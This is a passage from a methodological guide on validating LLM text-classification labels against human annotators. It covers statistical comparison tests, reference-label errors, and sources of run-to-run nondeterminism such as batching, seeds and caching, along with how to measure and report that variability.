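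Suppose the model and A tie on 82 of 100 articles, A does better on 12 and the model does better on 6. The model's average is 0.88 and A's is 0.94. With a margin of 0.15, the p-value is 0.018, so the model beats A if the result remains significant after the correction, even though A did better on twice as many articles. With a margin of 0.10, the p-value is 0.17 and the model does not beat A.

Calderon and colleagues found in their experiments that almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. They accept any margin that the researcher can reasonably justify, which leaves a lot of room to choose a convenient one. Researchers should therefore set the margin before seeing the results and also report the results for other margins.

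The experiments covered ten datasets and six models, including GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The results also show that a raw score means little without a human comparison. GPT-4o passed on a task with 16 types of word association, although it matched the majority label on only 38 percent of items. Pairs of human labellers agreed 33 percent of the time on that task. On a task that compared pairs of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched 68 percent and failed, despite a more generous margin. Pairs of human labellers agreed 66 percent of the time there.

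One weakness of the test is that it rewards agreement on common labels. When people rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, they gave a 5 in 89 percent of cases. Mistral-7B was the only model that also gave mostly 5s, and the only one that did well on this aspect. But its scores for the dataset as a whole correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.12). Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the texts to correct for such imbalance. Without the weights, a model could pass while missing most of the inconsistent summaries.

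Trying many models and prompts causes the winner's curse described in the previous section. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to grading students' answers. For 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. But only 42 percent of all 5,787 combinations passed, so the first figure is a best case.

The test also needs a small team whose members have each labelled enough texts, but in many crowdsourced datasets each worker labels only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor for such data. The new test repeatedly draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the model's label and recomputes Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if there is strong enough evidence that the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10 percent.

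Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed the task on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed a loneliness task on which human labellers agreed very well (alpha 0.90).

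One of the image datasets came with known correct answers, so the team could check the test's results against them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of these passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the method, although many text categories lack the kind of factual answer that exists for objects in photographs.

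Neither test can detect errors that the model shares with the labellers. Both are also of little use if the labellers hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass the newer test when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using this test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### Mistakes and defensible readings

The calculations so far treat disagreement as noise around a correct answer. Barbara Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), which Tichý and colleagues cite, is a standard reference for the opposing view that labellers may also disagree because a text supports more than one interpretation.

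Having the labellers discuss a disputed text helps to show whether one of them made a mistake or the text supports both labels. If both can still defend their choice from the text and the codebook, neither has made a mistake.

The researcher could then add a rule for such texts, which is reasonable when the aim is to count newspaper coverage consistently. In a study of which posts people find offensive, the rule would remove part of what the study set out to measure. Calderon and colleagues note that the person who recognises offensive content is often a single labeller from an underrepresented group, whom a majority vote would overrule.

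Omar and colleagues found a related problem in a dataset on whether chatbot replies are safe. When the researchers pooled all the labellers, four models passed their test. When they repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx labellers. A model can therefore be an acceptable substitute for a typical labeller without representing every group.

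### Scoring against all the labels

If labellers disagree because an article can reasonably be read in more than one way, the score can use the whole distribution of labels. Suppose six of ten people label an article "economy" and four label it "health". The model gets 0.6 points for "economy", 0.4 for "health" and none for "security". The model's average score over all articles is the probability that its label matches that of a randomly chosen labeller. The highest possible average is the mean share of labellers who chose each article's most popular label, which may be well below 1.

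If the model gives probabilities, the researcher can compare them with the labellers' shares. A simple measure of distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If the labellers' shares for an article are 0.60 economy and 0.40 health, a model that gives 0.90 and 0.10 has a distance of 0.30, while one that gives 0.55 and 0.45 has a distance of 0.05. Both models would label the article "economy" if limited to a single label.

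This approach assumes that the labellers resemble the people whose readings matter, and that few of their disagreements come from carelessness. It also needs many labels per text. If 60 percent of a population would choose "economy" and 40 percent "health", a random panel of five would have a majority for "health" 32 percent of the time.

In a 1979 paper on estimating observers' error rates, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene made the opposite assumption, that each text has one true label that nobody observes directly. Their method starts with a provisional answer, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each labeller confuses each category with each of the others. It then recalculates the probability of each possible label, giving more weight to the more accurate labellers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

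The result can overrule the majority. Suppose that A is right 95 percent of the time, while B and C are each right 70 percent of the time. A labels an article "security" and the other two do not. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the article is about security is:

0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.78

The method assumes that labellers err independently once the true label is fixed. If B and C misread the codebook in the same way, their frequent agreement makes them look accurate and A look inaccurate. Adding several LLMs as extra labellers is risky for the same reason, because models tend to make similar errors. A labeller who consistently holds a defensible minority view will also appear inaccurate.

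### Errors that models have exposed in reference labels

Checking where a model's labels differ from the reference labels can reveal mistakes in the reference. In one task, Tichý and colleagues had models sort 318 English "-ing" clauses into three grammatical types. The best run differed from the reference on only six. When the team inspected mismatches, they found 2 wrong reference labels and 15 potentially ambiguous ones. Because there were more debatable labels than errors in the best run, a difference of a few clauses between two good models is very weak evidence that one is better.

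*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used LLMs to search existing datasets for labelling errors and found error rates between 6 and 21 percent. When a model was more than 95 percent confident in a label that contradicted the human one, the human label was wrong over two thirds of the time. The paper concludes that such errors can make a model's performance look up to 15 percent worse than it is.

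Errors in the reference can also change which prompt looks best, as Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) found in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting*. They tested how well LLMs remove protected health information (details that could identify a patient) from 100 notes at a Texas children's hospital. Annotators had marked 5,322 such details. The models removed another 414 items, many of them local terms such as operating-room codes and abbreviations of the hospital's name, and each counted as a false positive. An expert reviewed 49 of these and confirmed that all were identifying details.

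The team then took the ten notes where the reference differed most from the models' output and added 227 missing items to the reference. On these notes, the recall of a basic prompt fell from 0.97 to 0.85. A prompt that named the local identifiers and warned against removing too much had a recall of 0.98. The basic prompt had scored higher against the original labels for all 100 notes, with an F1 of 0.918 compared with 0.893 for the other prompt. A hospital that relied on those scores would have chosen the prompt that left more identifying details in the notes.

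### Why re-checking only the disagreements favours the model

If a researcher corrects the reference labels only where they differ from the model's, the score can only rise, because with two categories every changed label turns a mismatch into a match. In the first example of this section, 1,000 texts would produce 140 mismatches. Even if the researcher settled each one by tossing a coin, agreement would rise from 86 to about 93 percent.

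Having a careful expert re-check mismatches does not fully solve the problem, because the expert never sees texts where the model's label and the original label are wrong in the same way. The table shows two cases in which an infallible expert re-checks every mismatch. In both, the model is right on 950 of the 1,000 texts and the original labels are right on 900.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
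|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Only the labels wrong | 95 | 60 |
| Only the model wrong | 45 | 10 |
| Score before re-checking | 86 percent | 93 percent |
| Score after re-checking | 95.5 percent | 99 percent |

The new score is close to the model's true accuracy of 95 percent if the errors are independent, but overstates it by four points if they are mostly shared. A real expert who can see the model's answer may also be inclined to accept it when a text is ambiguous.

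Medical researchers call this procedure discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, reports that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes a better approach, in which researchers ran further tests on mismatched samples and published the results but left the original scores unchanged.

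Palacios and colleagues acknowledge similar biases in their own correction. They chose the ten notes with the largest discrepancies, added only terms that the models had found, and may have missed other omissions. They therefore use the corrected notes only to compare prompts and methods with one another.

A researcher who wants a corrected score should also re-check a random sample of the agreements. The expert should see the disputed and agreed texts mixed together, without knowing which are which or which label came from the model. In the case where most errors are shared, 4.3 percent of the 930 agreements are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about four errors. Scaling up to all 930 gives about 40 errors, which brings the model's estimated accuracy back to about 95 percent. The estimate would be rough because it depends on so few errors, but the method no longer favours the model.

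### Hansen's test without human labels

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes a test for cases where no reliable human benchmark exists. It asks whether the model can use a label to write passages similar to the original:

1. The model labels a passage, for example as "negative".
2. The model writes many new passages with that label, following a prompt that describes the original's general subject, style and length.
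3. A second model converts all the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the researcher computes the average similarity between the original and the new ones.
4. The researcher repeats the comparison many times with a generated passage in place of the original. This shows how much similarity to expect if the label is right. If the original's average falls in the lowest 5 percent of these results, the label fails.

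Two preliminary checks guard against circular results. The model must return the intended label at least 90 percent of the time when it labels passages it generated, and passages written for different labels must be clearly distinguishable. If either check fails, the test is inconclusive.

The checks help find categories that a model cannot distinguish. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the checks on all five of Hansen's example passages when it chose between positive, neutral and negative. On a five-point scale, it labelled two of them "mostly negative", but it recognised only 7 and 5 percent of its own "mostly negative" passages as such. The main test also detected a clear error in which the model classified a passage from a bank's annual report as discussing investments.

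Hansen then applied the method to sentences from financial news that people had labelled by their likely effect on a company's share price. Of the 84 sentences that had unanimous human labels and passed the preliminary checks, the model's label matched the human one on 77. The test accepted 64 of these 77 model labels (83 percent) and five of the seven that differed from the human labels (71 percent). These rates are close, but seven sentences are too few for a firm comparison.

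Hansen suggests that the model noticed meanings that the people had missed. For example, one sentence was about expected restructuring costs of 30 million euros. People labelled it "neutral", while the model labelled it "negative", which is a sensible reading for an investor. But the same pattern would appear if the test often accepted wrong labels, and the results cannot rule that out.

The more serious problem is that the same model labels the passages and writes the new ones. Suppose it counts job security as "security", which the newspaper codebook places under economy. It could label an article about redundancies "security", write similar articles for that label and then label those "security" too. The label could pass every check despite being wrong under the codebook. Hansen acknowledges that matching errors in labelling and writing could escape detection but considers them very unlikely,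 although a model that consistently applies its own definition would make such errors.

The method also cannot test a category such as hate speech if the model refuses to write examples of it. The method can help a researcher discard vague categories and poor prompts before paying for human labels, but only people applying the codebook can show whether the model follows it.

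## Why the same text can get a different label on a second run

The same model, prompt and settings can give an article different labels on two runs for two reasons. The software usually picks each token partly at random, and the probabilities it picks from can shift slightly between runs. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random pick but not the small shifts, which come from the way servers do arithmetic.

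### From scores to a label

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature. A low temperature enlarges the differences between scores, so the top token gets most of the probability, and a high temperature shrinks those differences. The software then draws one token at random, using these probabilities.

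Suppose that each category name in the newspaper codebook is a single token, and that only "economy" and "health" have a real chance for a given article. The probability p of the favoured label then depends only on the temperature and the gap between the two scores:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

Two runs agree if both draw the favoured label or both draw the other one, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)².

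| Gap between scores | Temperature | Probability of the favoured label | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 96 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 79 percent |
| 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 61 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 52 percent |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.55 | 50 percent |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.52 | 50 percent |

With a gap of 0.2, the two runs agree about half the time at all three temperatures. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 would raise their agreement to 79 percent, which the clearer article already reaches at temperature 1.

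Most of the variation between runs therefore comes from borderline texts. Suppose 450 of the 500 newspaper articles have a gap of 6 and the other 50 have a gap of 0.2. At temperature 1, two runs would differ on about 27 articles, about 25 of them borderline. The runs would agree on about 95 percent of the sample even though the labels for one in ten articles would be close to random.

Many services also offer a setting called top-p, which limits the draw to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.8 and temperature 1, an article with a gap of 2 would always get its favoured label, because that label's probability of 0.88 already exceeds 0.8. An article with a gap of 0.2 could still get either label.

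### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

The softmax formula divides by the temperature, T, so T cannot be 0. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software usually treats temperature 0 as a special case and picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). Identical scores then always produce the same label, but the scores can change between runs.

Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

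In 2025, Horace He traced how this rounding reaches the user in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*:

1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, because this is faster.
2. The size of the batch depends on how many requests are arriving at that moment.
3. The programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, split long sums in different ways for different batch sizes.
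4. A different split changes the order of addition, so the rounding and the scores change slightly.
5. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, they can swap places.

The content of other people's requests has no effect on the label, but the number of requests can change it.

A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. Horace He therefore rejects the common alternative explanation that outputs vary because a GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. In the kernels that a language model normally uses to generate text, the finishing order does not affect the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the thread-order explanation, but its experiments are compatible with He's account, since changing the batch size and the hardware changed the output.

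To measure the effect, Horace He gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

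Reusing stored calculations can also change the output. In a classification job, every prompt usually opens with the same codebook, and many servers save the calculations for a repeated opening and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with small open models at temperature 0, sending one request at a time so that batch size could not vary. Repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations when reuse was off, but when it was on, the output could depend on which requests the server had handled earlier. Shuffling the order of the articles could therefore change the label an article gets.

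### Which labels numerical noise can change

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities by running questions 50 times in batches of different sizes, using four models and four kinds of processor. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when close to 0 or 1. The pattern was similar for all the models and processors, although larger batches produced somewhat more variation.

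The scores varied by similar amounts whether a token's probability was high or low, so the pattern comes from the softmax formula. With two labels at temperature 1, a small change in the gap between their scores changes a label's probability p by about p(1 − p) times the change in the gap. If noise widens the gap by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.525, while a probability of 0.98 rises only to 0.982.

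At temperature 0, noise changes the label only if it reverses the order of the top two tokens. Yuan and colleagues show such a reversal in two answers to the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.8 percent and "have" 43.9 percent. In the other, both had about 46.6 percent, with "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points. *Same Request, Different Answer* counted such reversals in a model whose weights were compressed to about four bits each, a common way to fit a model on a cheaper GPU. The chosen token changed at 19 of the 42 positions where the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart, and at none of the 8,038 where they were more than 3 apart.

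Fu and colleagues expect numerical noise to substantially affect text generated at temperatures above 0. For a one-token label, however, the random draw matters far more than the noise. If noise moved the favoured label's probability from 0.55 to 0.58, the chance that two runs agree would rise only from 50 to 51 percent.

They also suggest estimating a model's sensitivity to noise from the token probabilities of a single run. If a service returns probabilities with its labels, a researcher can use them to list the articles whose top two labels have similar probabilities. The labels of those articles are the most likely to change between runs, and those articles are often the most useful for a person to read.

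### Software that removes the noise

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they give up some shortcuts suited to particular batch sizes. In He's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved kernels. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models on a server, soon added a deterministic mode based on He's work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode took 34 percent longer on average with the two faster of three set-ups. In 50 trials per test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test.

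The slowdown can be larger on a busy server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests at once in SGLang, only one of which needed repeatable output. Speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Their system generates text at normal speed, rechecks the tokens of requests that need repeatable output in batches of a fixed size, and regenerates any that differ. It reached 911 tokens per second in the same test.

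Newer systems have reduced the slowdown further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels, built for that model, that barely slow text generation. *Detent* (2026) shows how to make SGLang and vLLM, another popular server program, batch-invariant at close to their normal speed.

Both programs still leave the feature off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that works on fairly recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists one option that turns it on when the server starts. With the slowdowns that LMSYS and He measured, a labelling job that normally takes ten hours would take about 13 to 16 hours, which most research projects can accommodate. But the feature has to be enabled on the server, so researchers who send their texts to a company's service depend on that company to enable it. Even then, the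 output may change on a different GPU or with a new version of the software.

### What a random seed fixes

When the temperature is above 0, the software makes its random draws with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. Suppose "economy" has a probability of 0.55 and "health" 0.45. The software assigns the numbers from 0 to 0.55 to "economy" and the rest to "health". If the seed leads to a draw of 0.56, the label is "health", as it will be whenever the probabilities and the draw are the same.

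A fixed seed repeats the random draw, but numerical noise can still change the probabilities. If noise raises the probability of "economy" to 0.57, a draw of 0.56 that previously gave another label now gives "economy". Seeds therefore work best with batch-invariant kernels, and vLLM and SGLang both support this combination at temperatures above 0.

Commercial services offer weaker guarantees of repeatability. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that a seed makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic". The service also returns a fingerprint, a code that changes when the company alters its systems. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* warns of a small chance that outputs differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says that some variation is "not uncommon" even then. OpenAI may also be phasing out seeds. In the forum thread *Is the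 seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that the company's newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated.

Fixing the seed also doesn't make a borderline label better justified. If a researcher runs the classifier ten times with the same seed and the software reproduces its output exactly, the consistency rate will be 100 percent, but another seed could still change the labels of many borderline articles. To find out how much the labels depend on chance, the researcher has to vary the seed or leave it unset.

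### Why reasoning before the label adds variation

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single changed token can alter everything that follows. Gond and colleagues had a small Llama model answer 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal traffic. The two answers were typically identical for hundreds of tokens, but diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

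Noise can change a one-token label at only one point. If, for illustration, each token had a 0.1 percent chance of differing between two runs, the chance of at least one difference would be 0.1 percent for a one-token label, 26 percent for 300 tokens of reasoning and 95 percent for 3,000. A longer category name adds little risk, because once the model has generated enough of the name to distinguish it from the others, the remaining tokens are nearly certain.

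Yuan and colleagues compared models that reason at length with ordinary models of similar size, using greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the 12 combinations, compared with 1.7 points for an ordinary model. But a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves accuracy by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviations were 1.0 points for the reasoning model and 0.8 for the ordinary one. Doing the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the variation, though it needs more computing power.

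Different reasoning often leads to the same answer. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, reusing stored calculations changed the text of 45 percent of a compressed model's solutions to 500 school mathematics problems, but only 12 of the 500 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A change in reasoning is more likely to change the label of a borderline article, because sensible reasoning can lead to either label.

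Reasoning can also hide how uncertain a label is. Suppose a text is about a hospital budget, and the codebook has no rule for that topic. The model might focus on patient care in 70 percent of runs and choose "health", and focus on the deficit in the other 30 percent and choose "economy". Two runs would then agree only 58 percent of the time. Yet the final label could have a probability of 0.99 in every run, because that probability is calculated after the model has written reasoning that points to the label. Token probabilities are therefore a poor way to identify borderline texts when the model reasons first.

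Researchers who want an explanation from a non-reasoning model can ask for the label first, so that the explanation cannot influence the label. This does not work with a reasoning model, which writes its reasoning before the answer even if the prompt asks only for a label.

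## Measuring variability across repeated runs

To measure how many labels change between runs, the researcher has the model label the whole reference sample again under the same conditions and compares the two sets of labels.

### Running the sample several times

Before the first run, the researcher fixes everything that could affect the labels: the prompt, the settings, the code that reads the output and the exact model version. A general name such as "latest" is not enough, because the provider can switch it to a new model between two runs. The settings should match those planned for the full collection. The researcher sends each article to the model in a separate request, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

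Many programs save each answer and return the saved copy when they receive the same request again. Researchers have to turn this caching off. Otherwise five runs produce five copies of one answer, and the consistency rate is 100 percent no matter how much the model's answers would vary.

The researcher then saves the raw output, the label and the time for every article in every run. The researcher compares the labels across runs, because the wording around them can vary without changing the classification. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times at temperature 0 on multiple-choice questions. On one set of 250 questions, GPT-4o did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any question, but it chose the same answer in all ten for 95 percent of the questions.

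Unreadable outputs should also be recorded. *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates agreement both with and without them. If a model labels an article "positive" twice and gives three unreadable answers, agreement is 100 percent when the unreadable answers are excluded and 40 percent when they count against the model.

### The spread of the score and the stability of the labels

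Suppose five runs over the 500 newspaper articles give macro F1 scores of 0.806, 0.799, 0.812, 0.803 and 0.810. The mean is 0.806, the range is 0.799 to 0.812 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The range and standard deviation describe the spread of the scores but don't show how many labels changed between runs.

The next table compares two of the runs article by article. Each run classifies 440 articles correctly, an accuracy of 88 percent.

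| | Run 2 right | Run 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 right** | 420 | 20 |
| **Run 1 wrong** | 20 | 40 |

Yet at least 40 labels changed, and more did if the runs made different mistakes on any of the 40 articles they both got wrong. Accuracy stayed the same because 20 labels went from correct to incorrect and 20 from incorrect to correct. If the two runs had made their errors on entirely different articles, 120 labels would have changed and accuracy would still have been 88 percent.

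The score can also change when most labels stay the same. If only ten labels changed but all ten went from right to wrong, the runs would agree on 98 percent of the articles while accuracy fell by two points. A researcher therefore needs to measure both the spread of the score and the stability of the labels. The spread matters most for a study that reports totals, such as the share of coverage about security. Label stability matters more if the researcher will use individual labels, for example to choose articles for close reading.

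Besides the consistency rate, researchers can measure label stability with pairwise agreement, the share of articles on which two runs agree, averaged over all pairs of runs. Kappa and alpha correct this figure for chance agreement, with each run treated as a separate labeller.

In the table, pairwise agreement is 92 percent. If both runs use the three categories as often as in the earlier confusion matrix, chance agreement is 48 percent and Cohen's kappa is 0.85. The benchmarking tool by Tichý and colleagues calculates Cohen's kappa for pairs of runs and shows it beside each run's accuracy and macro F1. Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to three or more runs.

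When a text can have several labels, a lenient measure of agreement can overstate a model's consistency. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), GPT-4 labelled descriptions of distorted thinking five times at temperature 0.5. More than 90 percent of the texts had at least one label that appeared in all five runs, but their other labels may have varied between runs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.78.

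### How much scores and labels vary in practice

F1 often varies little between runs on a large sample. *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,975 sentences from 500 radiology reports. The models first classified whether a sentence compared the X-ray with an earlier one, and then whether the patient's condition had improved, worsened or stayed the same. Each model ran five times at temperature 0.7 with different seeds. The standard deviation was between 0.09 and 0.51 percentage points for F1 on the first task, and between 0.15 and 0.70 points for micro F1 on the second. This suggests that aggregate results are stable, but dozens of individual labels could still have changed between runs and cancelled out in the score.

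Using several model calls for each text can make F1 vary much more between runs. Palacios and colleagues used models to remove identifying details from hospital notes. They ran their best methods five times on the ten notes with corrected reference labels. With a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0, F1 ranged from 0.905 to 0.910, with a standard deviation of 0.002. In a second method, Sonnet removed details liberally and Claude Opus 4.8 then restored those that seemed harmless. F1 for this method ranged from 0.890 to 0.942, with a standard deviation of 0.018.

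Most of the two-model method's variation came from how much Opus restored, and false positives ranged from 116 to 327. The service did not let the researchers set a temperature for Opus, which may explain part of the difference. A researcher who ran each method once and happened to get the 0.942 would have chosen the two-model method, even though four of its five runs scored below the single call.

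Megahed and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same label across repeated runs. They had 14 models classify each of 1,350 financial news articles five times, at temperature 0, as good or bad for a company's share price. The most consistent model, a version of Google's Gemma 3, gave the same label all five times for 98 percent of the articles. The least consistent, a very small DeepSeek reasoning model, did so for 76 percent, and a larger DeepSeek reasoning model was second lowest at 86 percent. Most of the others were above 90 percent.

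These models were also consistent without being accurate. When Megahed and colleagues compared the labels with actual share price movements, every model performed at chance level. The articles probably did not contain the information needed to predict the price, so repeated runs could not make the labels more accurate.

A high overall rate of agreement between runs can hide instability in the category that matters. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a small Llama model to search British police logs for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The model rated the evidence for each of the four as none, weak, moderate or strong. It labelled 3,850 text segments five times at temperature 0.7, producing 77,000 classifications.

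The most frequent label across the five runs was "none" in 85 percent of cases, and all five runs agreed in the vast majority of these. When the most frequent label was "strong", all five agreed only about half to two thirds of the time, and some segments received both "none" and "strong". Grouping texts by their most frequent label and calculating a consistency rate for each group would reveal this problem.

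Older results can vary much more between runs. In the 2024 tests by Atil and colleagues, a model's accuracy on a single task differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs, even at temperature 0. In one of the least stable cases, Mixtral, an open model, answered 75 of 100 college mathematics questions correctly in at least one run but only three correctly in all ten. Those models are now obsolete, but the advice to report the lowest and highest scores still makes sense. Atil and colleagues also found that the scores did not follow a bell curve, so a standard deviation alone could mislead.

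### How many runs to make

The consistency rate falls as researchers add runs, because each new run is another chance for a label to change. If a text has two possible labels and the model outputs the more likely one with probability p, the chance that all n runs give the same label is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that 450 of the 500 newspaper articles each get the same label in every run, and that the model gives each of the other 50 its most common label in 70 percent of runs.

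| Runs | Expected consistency rate | Expected pairwise agreement | Chance that an unstable article shows a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8 percent | 95.8 percent | 42 percent |
| 3 | 93.7 percent | 95.8 percent | 63 percent |
| 5 | 91.7 percent | 95.8 percent | 83 percent |
| 10 | 90.3 percent | 95.8 percent | 97 percent |

The model is equally stable in every row. A consistency rate of 94 percent from three runs is therefore no better than one of 90 percent from ten, and a published rate means little without the number of runs. Pairwise agreement does not depend on the number of runs in this way, so it is better for comparing studies.

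Two or three runs are enough to show that a setup is badly unstable, and five give a rough idea of the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the one calculated from five runs, or 0.7 to 1.8 times the one calculated from ten. These estimates are too imprecise to distinguish standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5 points, but the ninefold difference that Palacios and colleagues found is too large to be explained by having only five runs.

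Finding individual unstable texts takes more runs. If the model returns the same label for a text 90 percent of the time, the label will change at least once in five runs for only 41 percent of such texts, in ten runs for 65 percent and in 20 runs for 88 percent. To estimate the consistency rate for the whole collection, however, adding texts is usually better than adding runs. If 460 of 500 articles are stable over five runs, the Wilson interval for the rate is 89 to 94 percent, and more runs would not make it much narrower.

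Megahed and colleagues chose five runs as a compromise within the range of three to ten common in psychological measurement. An odd number also reduces ties. They calculated that estimating agreement to within 10 percentage points would take between 216 and 1,317 articles, depending on the agreement measure, after allowing for comparisons among seven models. They used slightly more than 1,317, which is more than most projects need.

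Numerical ratings need a different calculation because researchers can average them. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of a single rating divided by the square root of the number of runs. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) confirmed this with 5,000 ratings of one photograph of a lecture board, and settled on 50 runs because further runs barely reduced the standard error. But the benefit of each extra run shrinks gradually, so there is no natural stopping point. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 25 runs give a standard error of 0.1, which may be precise enough for some studies.

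### Combining run variation with sampling error

Five runs over the same 500 articles produce 2,500 labels, but the sample is still 500 articles. If it happens to include unusually many confusing hospital stories, they will lower the measured accuracy of all five runs. At 88 percent accuracy, treating the labels as 2,500 independent cases would give an interval of ±1.3 percentage points. The correct interval for a single run is ±2.8 points.

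The bootstrap avoids this mistake if each drawn article keeps its labels from all five runs. The researcher computes macro F1 separately for each run on the drawn articles and averages the five scores, so the interval describes the procedure's average score. With the 50 unstable articles from the previous example, averaging five runs would narrow the interval for accuracy from ±2.8 to ±2.6 points. Adding more runs would not bring it below about ±2.5, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from having only 500 articles. The money for four extra runs may therefore be better spent on more human labels.

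The radiology results show the same pattern. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had a micro F1 of 83.2 percent on the second task, with a bootstrap interval of 80.5 to 85.8, but the standard deviation between runs was only 0.15 points. Reporting "83.0 ± 0.15" as the model's overall uncertainty would make the result look many times more precise than it is.

If label changes between runs are independent across articles, the ordinary interval for a single run already allows for them. They also matter less in the full collection, because more of them cancel out. A standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs on 500 articles would shrink to about 0.04 points on 100,000.

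Something may also shift a whole run at once, such as a change on the company's server. The usual way to allow for this is to add the variances:

total standard error = √(sampling standard error² + standard deviation between runs²)

The earlier sampling error of 0.024 for macro F1 and a standard deviation of 0.005 between runs combine to a total error of 0.0245, so the interval hardly changes. If the runs differ only through independent label changes, this formula counts that variation twice and slightly overstates the error.

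Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, combined sampling error with run-to-run variation for seven models that labelled 3,000 tweets three times at temperature 1. The runs agreed well, with a median Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. Sampling error alone gave an interval of ±1.5 percentage points around the share of tweets with offensive language, and run-to-run variation widened it to ±1.6.

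Reiter and colleagues also varied the task in 12 reasonable ways, such as showing the model one tweet or six at a time, or asking about offensive language and hate speech together or separately. Including this variation, which repeated runs of one prompt cannot reveal, widened the interval to ±11.1 points. They therefore advise researchers who report a share to compare at least two reasonable versions of the task.

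### Majority voting over runs

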